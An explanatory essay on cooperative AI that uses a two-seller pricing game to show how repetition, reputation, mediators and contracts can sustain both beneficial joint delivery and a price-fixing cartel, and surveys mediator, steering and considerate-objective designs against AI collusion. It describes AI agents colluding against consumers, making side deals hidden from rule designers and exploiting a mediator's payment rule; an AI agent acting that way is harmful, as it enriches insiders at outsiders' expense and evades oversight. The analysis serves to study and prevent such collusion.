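# Making AI agents cooperate without letting them combine against outsiders

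## How cooperation among AI agents can harm people outside the group

AI agents are programs, today mostly built on large language models, that act for a person or an organisation by buying, selling, booking, negotiating and setting prices. As they become more common, they deal with one another more often, usually for owners who want different things. Researchers in cooperative AI study how such agents can reach results that suit all of them while each pursues its own owner's interest. Repeated dealings, reputation records, contracts and mediators all help, but they help any group, including one that gains at other people's expense. The same methods that let two shops' agents share a delivery van can also let them keep prices high for the shops' customers.

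An agent that takes part in such an arrangement, or the owner it acts for, is an *insider*. An *outsider* is anyone else the arrangement affects. Consumers are outsiders to a deal between shops, and so is a rival shop that the deal shuts out.

### Social dilemmas and what a mechanism adds

In a social dilemma, selfish incentives conflict with the collective good. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, gives a low-stakes example. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user choose later. That user would benefit, but if every assistant did this, hardly anyone could find a table.

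The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, uses a version in which a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the other player gains 2. Two cooperators end up with 2 points each and two defectors with 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, so two selfish players both defect, even though both would do better by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

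Tewolde and colleagues doubt that making agents kinder would hold up as a solution, since it depends on every user and every provider choosing to deploy a kind agent. Owners may not want one either. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which tests language-model agents in bargaining, gives the example of a person who shares banking credentials with an agent and does not want it to give indiscriminately to charity or accept a bad deal because the other side asked nicely. On this view, agents should cooperate only where both of them benefit. That is a sensible thing to want from one's own agent, but it does not take into account the effects on anyone else.

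A *cooperation mechanism* is an addition to a game's rules that makes mutual cooperation stable among players who stay selfish. *CoopEval* covers four kinds, and Tewolde gives everyday counterparts in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*. With repetition, the same players keep meeting, so a supplier gives good service today to keep the buyer tomorrow. With reputation, partners change but can look up each other's records, as buyers do on an online marketplace. A mediator is a third party that chooses actions for the agents that delegate to it, based on which agents have delegated. A navigation system that routes many drivers at once is similar. A contract attaches payments to actions, as when roommates agree that whoever leaves a mess pays for the cleaner. None of these mechanisms removes an option the players already had. An agent can reject a contract, and the mediator is *voluntary*,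 meaning that any agent may decline to use it.

Tewolde and colleagues leave non-binding communication off their list of cooperation mechanisms, along with advisers who can recommend actions but not carry them out, because defecting remains each agent's best choice. Sellers who want to raise prices together face the same problem. In a single encounter, a rational rival has no reason to rely on a promise to charge more unless something makes the promise worth keeping, as a cooperation mechanism does.

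### When cooperation is the failure

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems first by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Where they do, agents with the same goal can miscoordinate, like two cars trained on the driving conventions of different countries. Agents with different goals can fall into conflict, which the survey defines broadly as any outcome that could be made better for some agents without being made worse for the others. Where people want the agents to compete, as in a market, the failure is collusion, in which they cooperate instead. We therefore can't tell whether two agents that stick to a joint plan are a success or a failure from their conduct towards each other alone, and have to look at who else the plan affects.

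Hammond and colleagues describe collusion, in its usual sense, as secretive cooperation that harms another party and often breaks a law or rule. They find this definition hard to apply to AI. It is difficult to ascribe an intention to a simple trading algorithm, and existing law may not cover what such algorithms do. The distinction between explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, where they do not, may also be less clear for systems that communicate very differently from people. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses a definition that requires neither secrecy nor intention, on the grounds that the harm is the same without them. The simplest working definition is that collusion is cooperation among insiders that harms outsiders. It is tacit when it arises without communication or agreement.

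Markets are the standard example of successful cooperation that harms outsiders, but there are others. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), an early agenda for the field, mentions criminals who use reputation systems to trade on the dark web, students who share answers in an exam, and peer reviewers who ask authors for payment.

### Two sellers and their customers

A small invented market makes the difference exact. Two sellers each choose one of three actions. A seller can charge a low price (L) and deliver its own goods. It can charge a low price and open its vans and depots to the rival's parcels as well, which is joint delivery (J). Or it can charge a high price (H). The sellers choose at the same time, and the game is the same for both. Each earns the following profit:

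| Own choice | Rival plays L | Rival plays J | Rival plays H |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| J | 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The top row has the highest payoff in every column, so L is the best choice whatever the rival does. A seller that plays L against J has the rival carry its parcels and gives nothing in return, and a seller that plays L against H takes the rival's customers. Both sellers therefore play L, and LL is the only Nash equilibrium. The price they charge at LL is the *competitive price*, the equilibrium price when sellers meet only once.

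Three outcomes matter for the comparison. The consumers' figure is consumer surplus, what buyers gain from their purchases beyond what they pay.

| Outcome | Each seller | Consumers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL: both compete | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| JJ: both share delivery | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| HH: both charge the high price | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Both JJ and HH are cooperation in the game-theoretic sense, since each seller resists a temptation and both do better than at LL. JJ is worth having because the sellers gain 2 between them and the consumers gain 1. HH is a cartel, in which the sellers gain 4 and the consumers lose 6. If the sellers can have either, they prefer HH.

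### A theorem that covers cartels

The central theoretical result in *CoopEval* applies to any one-shot game with finitely many players and actions. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player strictly prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the game, a mediator or contracts make it possible for the players to obtain that outcome's payoffs in equilibrium. The same is true under repetition and under full reputation if the future matters enough. (With full reputation, a player sees what its partner did in the past, what that partner's earlier partners had done, and so on back.) The equilibrium is also subgame perfect, a demanding condition that requires each player's plan to remain its best reply from every point in the game onwards, so players would carry out the threats that sustain the equilibrium.

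The proof ideas were already known for each mechanism separately, and they all rely on a threat to return to the bad equilibrium. The two sellers can use that threat to sustain either JJ or HH.

When the game is repeated, both sellers charge the high price, H, as long as both have always done so. After any lapse, they play L forever. Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next round relative to this one. A probability δ that there will be a next round has the same effect. Keeping to H earns 4 in every round, for a total of 4/(1 − δ). Undercutting earns 5 once and 2 in each later round, for a total of 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to H is therefore at least as good when δ is 1/3 or more. For joint delivery, cooperating earns 3/(1 − δ) and defecting earns 3.5 + 2δ/(1 − δ), so the threshold is again 1/3. In this market, any δ high enough to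 sustain the delivery scheme also sustains the cartel.

Full reputation works much the same way when partners change. Every seller starts with a good label and loses it by failing to play its part against a partner with a good label. Sellers play L whenever they meet someone with a bad label.

A mediator can get sellers to cooperate even if they interact only once. Suppose it announces that it will play H for both sellers if both delegate, and L for a seller that delegates alone. A seller whose rival delegates then earns 4 by delegating too and at most 2 by staying out, so both delegate. If the mediator announces J instead of H, delegating earns 3 and staying out still earns at most 2, so both sellers delegate in that case as well.

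Suppose the sellers sign a contract under which each seller that charges the high price (H) collects 4 from the other. H is then the best choice whatever the rival does. When both sellers choose H, the payments cancel and each keeps its payoff of 4. A contract that attaches the same payment to joint delivery (J) makes J the best choice.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that the good equilibrium exists, but they point out that the old one, in which sellers always play L and reject every contract, remains an equilibrium too. Whether real agents find the better outcome has to be tested by experiment. In the *CoopEval* trials, language models found it much more often under some mechanisms than others.

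The theorem's condition applies to "every player", which does not include outsiders. The consumers in the example lose 6 units of surplus under the cartel, but they are not players in the sellers' game, so their loss does not affect whether the condition is met. HH meets it because each seller gets 4 rather than 2. Outsiders also have no say when the insiders choose the mechanism themselves. In *CoopEval*, the agents propose mediators or contracts and then vote on them. Two sellers following that procedure would have an incentive to approve the mediator for high prices over the one for joint delivery.

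Suppose we add the consumers to the game as a third player. HH now fails the condition, since consumers get 4, down from 10, while JJ still passes because they get 11. The condition sorts the two outcomes correctly, but that alone doesn't protect the consumers. The theorem no longer guarantees the cartel, but if the consumers have no move to make, the two sellers can still sustain it in a repeated game with the same threat as before. The consumers' loss will make a difference only if the agents or their mediator give it weight, or if the consumers or someone acting for them have some power over the arrangement.

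In the Traveler's Dilemma, one of the games in *CoopEval*, price-fixing counts as cooperation. Two sellers each pick a price level from \$2 to \$5. The cheaper seller wins market share, and step-by-step reasoning drives both down to \$2, where each earns 2. If they cooperate fully, both choose \$5 and earn 5 each. The game does not include buyers. *CoopEval* rescales payoffs so that 0 stands for universal defection and 1 for full cooperation. Economists who study price-fixing use a *collusion index* that is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. Some compute it from profits, and that version equals the *CoopEval* score for this game.

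Tewolde and colleagues warn in their impact statement that mutually beneficial outcomes may be undesirable for society when the cooperating agents disregard others' interests, as in collusion, and they recommend caution in using the research. In the later essay, Tewolde asks that evaluations establish who benefits and who is left worse off, "rather than treating more cooperation as inherently safer." Tewolde lists as ongoing work the question of whether mechanisms can support beneficial cooperation without also facilitating collusion against third parties.

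### How far the overlap goes

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the conditions under which collusion lasts among people and firms: a small set of actors who meet repeatedly and can observe one another, large mutual gains, high barriers to entry, close monitoring inside the group with credible punishment for cheats, and weak monitoring from outside. Repetition and reputation systems promote cooperation by providing the same repeated contact, observation and punishment. Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of telling beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion the "boundary problem" and list it as an open challenge.

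*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* hypothesizes that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate tend to be good on balance. It argues that cooperators gain directly, while harm to those left out is a second-order effect that will often be smaller. Coercive skills tend to grow alongside cooperative ones, but they largely cancel out when everyone has them. Large inclusive structures also seem to have done better than small parasitic ones in both biological and cultural evolution. The paper leaves open when the hypothesis holds, and the two sellers show one way it can fail, where the second-order effect of their cartel is a loss of 6 against a direct gain of 4. The argument depends heavily on the improvements being widely shared, and in this market the sellers have the mechanism while the consumers have nothing comparable.

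Whether cooperation harms outsiders can only be judged by measuring their welfare separately. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a "Price of Cooperation", which is the change in total welfare when a coalition moves from a baseline to a joint plan, divided by the baseline total. Cooperation counts as benign if the result is positive and harmful if it is negative. With LL as the baseline, joint delivery scores 3/14, about +0.21, and the cartel scores −2/14, about −0.14, so the measure classifies both correctly. But because it adds everyone's welfare together, gains to the sellers can hide losses to consumers. A plan that paid each seller 6 and left consumers with 7 would total 19 and score +0.36, although consumers had lost 3. A collusion index computed from profits can make the opposite error, flagging cooperation that benefits consumers. It gives joint delivery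 a score of 0.5, halfway to monopoly, even though consumers are better off than under competition.

### Five families of proposals and one test

When Hammond and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025 they found few proposals for mitigating AI collusion, most of them for narrow economic settings. They cite a framework by Foxabbott and colleagues that treats the task as one of changing the agents' actions, observations or rewards. The proposals that aim to keep the useful cooperation as well fall into five families:

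- Objectives that count outsiders make the agents or their mediator weigh other people's gains and losses when choosing a joint plan.
- Payments or vetoes for third parties make insiders compensate those they harm, or let those people refuse the plan.
- Limits on what rivals can see make it harder for a seller to notice that another has undercut it, and so weaken the threat that holds a cartel together.
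- Randomness in what agents do or observe makes a rival's conduct harder to predict and to police.
- Mediators run by a regulator leave the choice of joint plans to a public body instead of the sellers.

All five devices can be judged by whether they allow JJ and block HH. A rule that stopped the sellers from coordinating on anything would prevent the cartel, but it would also prevent joint delivery and hold the total at 14 instead of 17. Idowu and colleagues raise the same worry about heavy sanctions, which can make agents so cautious that they give up legitimate cooperation. A device that meets both conditions as designed can still fail in use if the sellers restore HH through a *side deal*, an agreement among insiders that the designer of the rules does not see or control.

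## Theory: mediators that must also protect outsiders

A public body could run a mediator more readily than the other mechanisms that make cooperation stable, because whoever operates a mediator writes its plan. How much the mediator can protect outsiders depends on the plan's goal and on what the insiders can do if they reject the plan.

### How a mediator works

The standard model comes from *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009). The mediator first publishes a plan that lists the actions it will take for every group of players who might delegate. Each player then either picks an action or delegates the choice to the mediator, without seeing what the others do. The mediator plays the actions listed for the group that delegated, and the other players' own choices stand. *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games* (Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues) lets the mediator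 randomise by allowing each entry in the plan to be a probability distribution. A *mediated equilibrium* is a plan under which each player does best by delegating if all the others delegate.

In *Group Dominant Strategies*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compare the plan to a contract that players are free to sign. Their mediator cannot redesign the game, force anyone to act, collect payments from the players or forbid an action. No matter who signs, the players end up at an outcome of the original game, with its original payoffs.

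Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, works through a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 6 while the cooperator gets nothing. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. The game then has a third option (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
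|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| Defect | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Delegate | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

If the other player cooperates or defects, delegating earns the same as defecting, because the mediator defects for a lone delegator. If the other player also delegates, delegating earns 4 and defecting earns only 1. Delegating is therefore never worse than any other choice and sometimes better, so a player can choose it without trusting the other. The two players also could not both do better by deviating together, which is what "strong" means in Monderer and Tennenholtz's title. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but neither player would lose anything by delegating instead.

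### The same mediator with two objectives

In the market with two sellers, the sellers' combined profit is 8 at HH, 6 at JJ and 4 at LL, so a mediator that maximises profit announces H. Adding consumer surplus makes the totals 12, 17 and 14, so a mediator that maximises this sum announces J. Both mediators play L for a lone delegator, and the sellers would accept either plan.

The mediator can favor JJ even if it gives consumer surplus less weight than profit. If a unit of consumer surplus has weight w relative to a unit of profit, HH scores 8 + 4w and JJ scores 6 + 11w, so JJ scores higher when w is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

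Much of the literature on mediators in effect sets w to zero. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) recounts Monderer and Tennenholtz's proof that in any symmetric game, where the players are interchangeable, some mediator achieves the highest possible total payoff in equilibrium. That total includes only the players' payoffs. The sellers' game is symmetric, so the theorem implies that some mediator can sustain their cartel in equilibrium. Ivanov and colleagues call the mediator a benevolent entity and define its reward as the sum of the delegating agents' rewards.

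In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021) propose a gentler design. Each player submits an action and says whether it delegates. The mediator then changes the delegators' actions to raise their total payoff as much as possible without leaving any of them worse off than under the submitted actions. If both sellers submit L and delegate, the mediator switches them to HH. The guarantee covers only players who delegate, so it doesn't protect the consumers, who have no action to delegate.

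### What sellers can refuse

A seller can always turn the mediator down and play L, which earns at least 2 whatever the other seller does, so no mediated equilibrium can leave a seller with less than 2. Suppose another plan gave each seller 1.5 and the consumers 13. Its total of 16 would exceed the 14 of plain competition, but neither seller would accept it.

Threats can loosen this participation limit in other games. McAleer and colleagues describe a "punishing" mediator that uses the players who delegated to hurt anyone who did not. On a restaurant-booking platform, it would send all its users to the restaurant that the one independent diner had picked. A player who refuses to delegate can then end up worse off than with no mediator, so players may accept a plan that gives them less than they would get without one. The least a player would accept is what it can guarantee itself against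 the delegators' harshest punishment. Between the two sellers, that punishment is L, which the rival would have played anyway, so this floor equals the competitive profit of 2. Punishment also hurts the delegators who carry it out. In simulations by McAleer and colleagues, very few learning agents delegated to the punishing mediator when the games had many actions.

### When there is no shared gain

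Participation rules out plans that hurt the sellers. If the mediator also rejects plans that hurt the consumers, it needs an outcome that leaves both sides better off than LL, such as JJ. If joint delivery is impossible and every way of raising the sellers' profit hurts the consumers, the mediator can do no better than announce L, which the sellers would have played without it. A mediator that only weighs the two sides against each other would value LL at 4 + 10w and HH at 8 + 4w, so it would run the cartel whenever w was below 2/3.

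A mediator that protects consumers is therefore worth having only in markets where gains can come from something other than the price. In other markets, a regulator that set one up would give sellers a place to coordinate and get nothing in return.

### A rival mediator

Suppose the regulator offers its mediator for joint delivery, and the sellers' trade association offers another that plays H for both if both delegate to it. Each mediator plays L for a seller that delegates to it alone. A seller's profit then depends on which mediator each of them uses:

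| Own choice | Rival uses the regulator's | Rival uses the association's |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's mediator | 3 | 2 |
| Association's mediator | 2 | 4 |

If both sellers use the regulator's mediator, a seller that leaves alone cuts its profit from 3 to 2, but both gain by leaving together. If they can talk to each other, they have no reason to lie about where they are going, because each wants the other to come along.

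The association can also remove the need to talk. It could play H if both sellers sign up, and otherwise pass the lone seller's delegation on to the regulator's mediator. Signing then carries no risk, because a seller that signs alone still earns 3, and it earns 4 if the other signs too.

To keep the sellers, the regulator's mediator needs exclusivity, compulsion or a subsidy. Exclusivity means that no other mediator may act for the sellers, and that the regulator's mediator refuses delegations that arrive through a third party. Even then, sellers who meet repeatedly can sustain HH without any mediator if δ is at least 1/3. Compulsion removes the right to refuse, so the participation limit no longer applies. The mediator then becomes what Davis and colleagues call a dictator, an authority that imposes the outcome it chooses.

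A subsidy would have to exceed 1 per seller to beat the cartel's 4. If the consumers paid for it, their surplus would fall from 11 to just under 9. That is much more than the 4 they get under the cartel but less than the 10 they get when the sellers compete, so the subsidy is worth paying for only if a cartel is the realistic alternative.

### Weaker and stronger powers

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position: Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, apply mediation one step earlier, when owners choose the model, prompts and tools of the agent they will deploy. The paper considers mediators that could ban options, make payments, send private recommendations or control information.

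Their example of a ban concerns two owners whose agents will bargain over a contract. Each owner chooses an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. In the only equilibrium, both choose the cheap model, the second owner adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. If the platform forbids the tool, both still choose the cheap model, but their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85, raising the total from 7.80 to 8.47.

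The ban leaves the second owner 0.05 worse off. A voluntary mediator could not have reached this outcome, because the second owner can secure 3.90 by refusing and keeping the tool. It could have reached a different improvement, in which both sides use expensive models and no tool, which gives the owners 3.91 and 4.23, a total of 8.14. The ban achieves more because it does not need the consent of the owner who loses.

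In the sellers' market, banning H would not be enough to produce joint delivery, because L would still be each seller's best choice. But with H banned, JJ would be the most profitable plan a mediator could offer, so even the trade association's mediator would choose it, and the regulator would not have to worry about a rival mediator. Combining the ban with a mediator therefore passes the test of allowing JJ and blocking HH. H is a labelled action in the model, but it would be hard to recognise in a real market, where a high price may reflect high costs.

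A mediator can sometimes bring about an outcome by promising a payment it never has to make. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two owners choose a communication format for their agents. If both choose free-form language, they earn 5 and 3. If both choose structured messages, they earn 3 and 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. The mediator promises the first owner a bonus of 6 for choosing language when the second chooses structure. Language is then the first owner's best choice whatever the second chooses, so the second chooses it too and the mediator owes nothing. Tennenholtz's general rule is that a mediator can bring about an outcome this way at no cost exactly when the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium.

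Joint delivery is not an equilibrium, because a seller that plays J against J would gain 0.5 by switching to L. To prevent this, the mediator would have to pay each seller at least 0.5 every time, or 1 in total, which is all that consumers gain from joint delivery. The sellers would then earn 3.5 each, still less than the cartel's 4.

A mediator that can only make private recommendations has less power. It draws a joint plan at random from a distribution that everyone knows, and tells each player only its own part. If every player does best by following the advice when the others follow theirs, the result is a *correlated equilibrium*. With the two communication formats, the mediator can toss a coin to decide whether to recommend language or structure to both players. Each owner then earns 4 on average, and neither is permanently favoured.

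This power has no effect between the two sellers. L is the best choice whatever the rival does, so a seller advised to play J or H will play L. Davis and colleagues give an example of how much is lost without delegation. Several computing jobs each pick one of two machines. The first costs nothing unless every job uses it, in which case it costs each job 1. The second always costs slightly more than 1. All n jobs pick the first machine, for a total cost of n. If they all delegate to a mediator, it can send one randomly chosen job to the second machine, which reduces the total to slightly more than 1. An adviser cannot achieve this, because no job would follow a recommendation to use the second machine.

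Controlling information matters only if the players lack some of it. Madmon and Tennenholtz imagine a platform that knows what its users like and selectively reveals this to agent developers. The two sellers in the example already know every payoff, so a mediator has nothing to reveal to them, but real sellers rarely know one another's costs or demand.

*When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies a mediator that starts with no information, collects private reports from competing sellers and privately recommends a price to each. One motivating case is RealPage, whose software combined nonpublic data from competing landlords to recommend rents. If each seller's private information is about its own costs, no such mediator can change prices. A high-cost seller wants to charge more, but it gains less from a rival's higher price because its margin is thinner. The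 mediator therefore cannot reward honest reports with recommendations that sellers would also want to follow.

When the sellers' private information is about demand, a scheme can work if the weakest possible demand is far enough below the average. A seller that reports weak demand accepts lower prices from its rivals on average, and in return the mediator sometimes tells it that the others reported weak demand too. Whenever such a scheme is possible, some version of it makes every seller better off, whatever its demand. Public announcements by the sellers cannot do the same in this setting if prices are above cost, so a mediator that only passes on hints can raise the sellers' joint profit when open talk would not. The welfare gains that Dai and Merotto calculate go to the sellers.

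### Adding the outsiders to the model

Madmon and Tennenholtz concede that mediation can affect "entities outside the modeled interaction". A rule against certain design choices may hurt the firms whose tools suit those choices. Their bargaining example contains such a firm, although they do not draw the connection. The seller of the market-price tool loses a customer when the platform bans the tool, and the total of 8.47 omits that loss. They reply that a careful designer can model the affected parties as players, then either require that nobody ends up worse off or penalise plans that impose large losses on anyone.

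The reply works in theory. If the Pareto mediator treated the consumers as a third delegator, two sellers that submitted L would get JJ, because HH would leave the consumers worse off. But only the mediator's rule protects them. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) mentions a game with a third player who has only one action and loses 10 whenever the other two make the same choice. Such a player cannot deviate, refuse or punish, so its presence doesn't change which outcomes are equilibria. Its losses matter only if the mediator's objective includes them, and a rival mediator's objective may leave them out.

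Someone also has to decide who is on the list. Joint delivery fills the sellers' own vans, so a courier firm that used to carry some of the parcels may lose business. If it loses 4, counting that loss lowers the total at JJ from 17 to 13, which is below the 14 of plain competition. Any loss to the courier would block the plan under a rule that nobody may end up worse off. Sellers who draw up the list have a reason to keep it short, but a list that includes everyone gives a veto to anyone who would lose even a little.

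Someone must then represent the people on the list. Sellers' choices reveal something about their interests, but the consumers in this game make no choice that the mediator can observe. A regulator or consumer body would have to estimate their surplus, which the example assumes to be 10, 11 or 4. If the estimate decides whether a plan goes ahead or how much compensation is due, the consumers' representative has a reason to overstate the harm and the sellers to understate it. Dai and Merotto show that it can be impossible to get honest reports even from sellers whose joint profit would rise if they pooled what they knew. There is little reason to expect more honesty from parties whose interests conflict. Modelling outsiders as players is sound advice, but it doesn't settle who may add people to the list or whose estimates the mediator should trust.

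### Steering agents that learn

A good plan may go unused because it is still an equilibrium for nobody to delegate. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a mediator can guide learning agents to an equilibrium of its choice without paying them indefinitely.

The only assumption about the agents is that they have *no regret*, meaning that an agent's average payoff over time is at least about as high as the best fixed strategy would have earned against the same play by the others. Many standard learning algorithms have this property. The agents play the same game for T rounds, and after each round the mediator may pay them but not fine them. The mediator succeeds if play approaches the target while the average payment per round approaches zero.

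In games with a single simultaneous move and payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the mediator pays nothing to a player that departs from the target. A player that does its part gets a small payment α if everyone else did theirs, and 1 + α if somebody did not. The extra 1 covers anything the player could lose by doing its part when others don't, so doing its part is always better by at least α. Each departure therefore adds at least α to a player's regret. Because total regret grows more slowly than time, departures become rare, and the mediator usually pays each player only α, which it sets lower the longer the game will run.

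If regret grows with the square root of T, as it does for common algorithms, the average payment and the distance from the target both shrink at least as fast as T to the power −1/4. The total paid can still grow, but more slowly than time. If the game runs 10,000 times as long, the bound on the total rises 1,000-fold and the bound on the average payment falls to a tenth. No fixed total budget is enough, because the regret that the learners may accumulate grows with time, and they can stay in the bad equilibrium until the mediator runs out of money.

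The mediator in this model knows the game, including every player's payoffs, and a bound on the players' regret. It also observes what they do in each round. The target must already be an equilibrium, and if it requires players to randomise, the mediator must send them recommendations as well as payments. Steering is harder in games with several moves if the mediator sees only the moves that players actually make. In that case, the largest payment it may need to offer in a round grows with T, and the average payment shrinks more slowly.

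*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) removes the most demanding of these requirements, that the mediator know the players' payoffs. Its mediator steers the players while learning, from how they respond to its payments, how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. The mediator sees only the outcome of each round, yet its average payment still approaches zero. The payments must provoke responses that reveal the agents' preferences while also moving those responses towards the social optimum, a tension that *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) also addresses.

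However, the method cannot reveal what outsiders want. Consumers with no move in the game do not respond to payments, so the mediator learns nothing about their losses. Yorulmaz and Başar assume that the mediator knows its own objective from the start, so that objective must already include any concern for consumers.

For the two sellers, steering alone cannot produce joint delivery at a vanishing cost, because JJ is not an equilibrium of their game. Each seller would gain 0.5 per round by switching to L, and the mediator would have to keep covering that difference. Steering works much better alongside the regulator's mediator, because delegation by both sellers is then an equilibrium, and small, shrinking payments can move learning agents to it from LL. These payments can also keep the sellers there when the trade association offers HH, without the permanent subsidy of more than 1 each,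 as long as the sellers learn separately and never move jointly. The association could use the same payments to steer the sellers to its own mediator.

Sellers that plan together could also exploit the payment rule. Payoffs in this market run from 0 to 5, so under the rule a seller that delegates while the other does not gets a bonus of slightly more than 5. If the two take turns playing L instead of delegating, each earns 2 in every round plus the bonus in every other round. That averages at least 4.5, which is more than the cartel pays. The theorem does not cover these sellers, because each would have regret in the technical sense. Given what the other did, it could have earned more by delegating in the rounds when it played L.

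## Theory: counting, paying or consulting the outsiders

Consumers can influence a deal between sellers without running the mediator. The sellers' agents may have objectives that count consumers' gains and losses, or consumers may hold a stake in the deal, such as a share of the profits, a veto, a right to damages or a place in the contract. Such objectives work only if somebody chooses to give them to the agents, whereas a stake has to work on sellers that pursue only profit.

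### Agents that count other people

The simplest objective of this kind adds the outsiders' welfare, multiplied by a weight w, to the insiders' payoff. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) uses it in reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect reward. The agent receives its own reward plus a "caring coefficient", which corresponds to w, times an estimate of how well others do.

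In one experiment, two agents move around a grid and lose points as time passes. Each has to build a box in a factory that has only one key. The first agent learns, while the second follows a fixed routine. If the first agent leaves with the key, the second cannot finish and loses 100 points.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
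| From 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so it will return the key if it gives the second agent's points any weight above 1/90. If the weight is above 1, the first agent also lets the second go first, which moves 8 points from the first to the second without raising the total.

The critical weight is the insider's loss divided by the outsider's gain. The sellers' mediator has a threshold of 2/7 because moving from HH to JJ lowers the sellers' combined profit by 2 and brings consumers 7. If the sellers' own agents have the objective instead, each compares the consumers' whole gain with only its own lost profit of 1, so the threshold falls to 1/7.

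That lower figure assumes that both agents are considerate. A selfish rival could refuse any deal except HH, and a considerate agent would accept unless it ranked LL (2 + 10w) above HH (4 + 4w). The considerate agent therefore needs a weight above 1/3 to stop the cartel on its own.

Alamdari and colleagues also try a version that penalises harm relative to the starting point but gives no credit for benefits. With LL as the starting point, the consumers then count for 10 at JJ instead of 11, and the mediator needs a weight above 1/3 to prefer JJ to HH.

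### Setting the weight and measuring welfare

A weight that works in one market can fail in another. In one of the markets in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), total welfare is 260 per period at any price, so the price only determines how consumers and firms split it. Consumers gain exactly what firms give up, so the threshold weight on consumers' gains is exactly 1. A mediator with a weight of 0.9 would still choose the highest price.

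The weight can also be too high. If it is above 1.5, a mediator would prefer the plan that gives each seller 1.5 and the consumers 13 over joint delivery, but the sellers would reject that plan.

Alamdari and colleagues warn that agents' rewards may be on very different scales, which makes the coefficients hard to set. Money provides a common scale in a market, but someone still has to decide what to measure. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), which studies markets where an AI agent picks the seller, defines consumer surplus as quality minus price. Under one condition, this surplus fell from 0.303 to 0.191, a loss of 37%. An objective based only on prices would leave out any part of such a loss that came from worse goods.

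Counting only consumers can also mislead. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), consumer surplus in a market that paired GPT and DeepSeek agents was 91% of the way from its monopoly level to its competitive level. But this gain came from drifting prices that also destroyed the sellers' profits, not from useful competition. In a market with only GPT agents, total surplus was below its monopoly level by more than three times the gap between its monopoly and competitive levels.

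Measurement errors change the weight a mediator needs. If its estimate captured only half of the difference of 7 between JJ and HH for consumers, the threshold would double to 4/7.

A regulator that runs the mediator can choose w and publish it. Requiring a certain weight in private agents is much harder, because the regulator sees their prices but not their objectives. Alamdari and colleagues add that whoever sets the coefficient could also use it to make an agent hurt others. A seller might want an agent that puts a negative weight on a rival, for example.

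### Why an owner would give up profit

An owner whose agent insists on joint delivery earns 3 per round instead of the 4 it would have earned in a cartel. Research on corporate social responsibility offers one reason to accept such an agent. In *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility* (Planer-Friedrich and Sahm, 2017), each firm publicly commits to maximize profit plus a chosen weight times consumer surplus, and then chooses how much to produce. The owners want only profit, but they all choose a positive weight, because a firm committed to producing more leads its rivals to produce less and so wins a larger share of the market.

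When every firm does this, none gains an advantage and all earn less. With two firms, their formula gives a weight of about 0.22, which makes each firm's profit 23% lower and consumer surplus 37% higher than if neither had made the commitment. The weight shrinks as the number of firms grows, to about 0.09 with ten. Hamada's *A Duopoly of Strategic CSR Firms* also finds lower profits and higher social welfare when two such firms compete.

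Planer-Friedrich and Sahm cite GlaxoSmithKline as a real example. In 2012 the drug company set up a unit for the least developed countries and rewarded it for sales volume instead of profit. Prices there fell, other drug companies copied the idea, and competition intensified.

This motive depends on firms competing through quantities. When they compete through prices, a commitment to charge less leads the rival to charge less too, so the owner has nothing to gain and chooses a weight of zero. The two sellers in the example compete on price, so their owners would need another reason to count consumers, which a stake held by the consumers can supply.

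### Profit shares and vetoes

The table gives each seller's profit under three kinds of stake. The last row uses triple damages and a 15% chance of having to pay them.

| Consumers' stake | HH | JJ | LL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Half of all profits, without a vote | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
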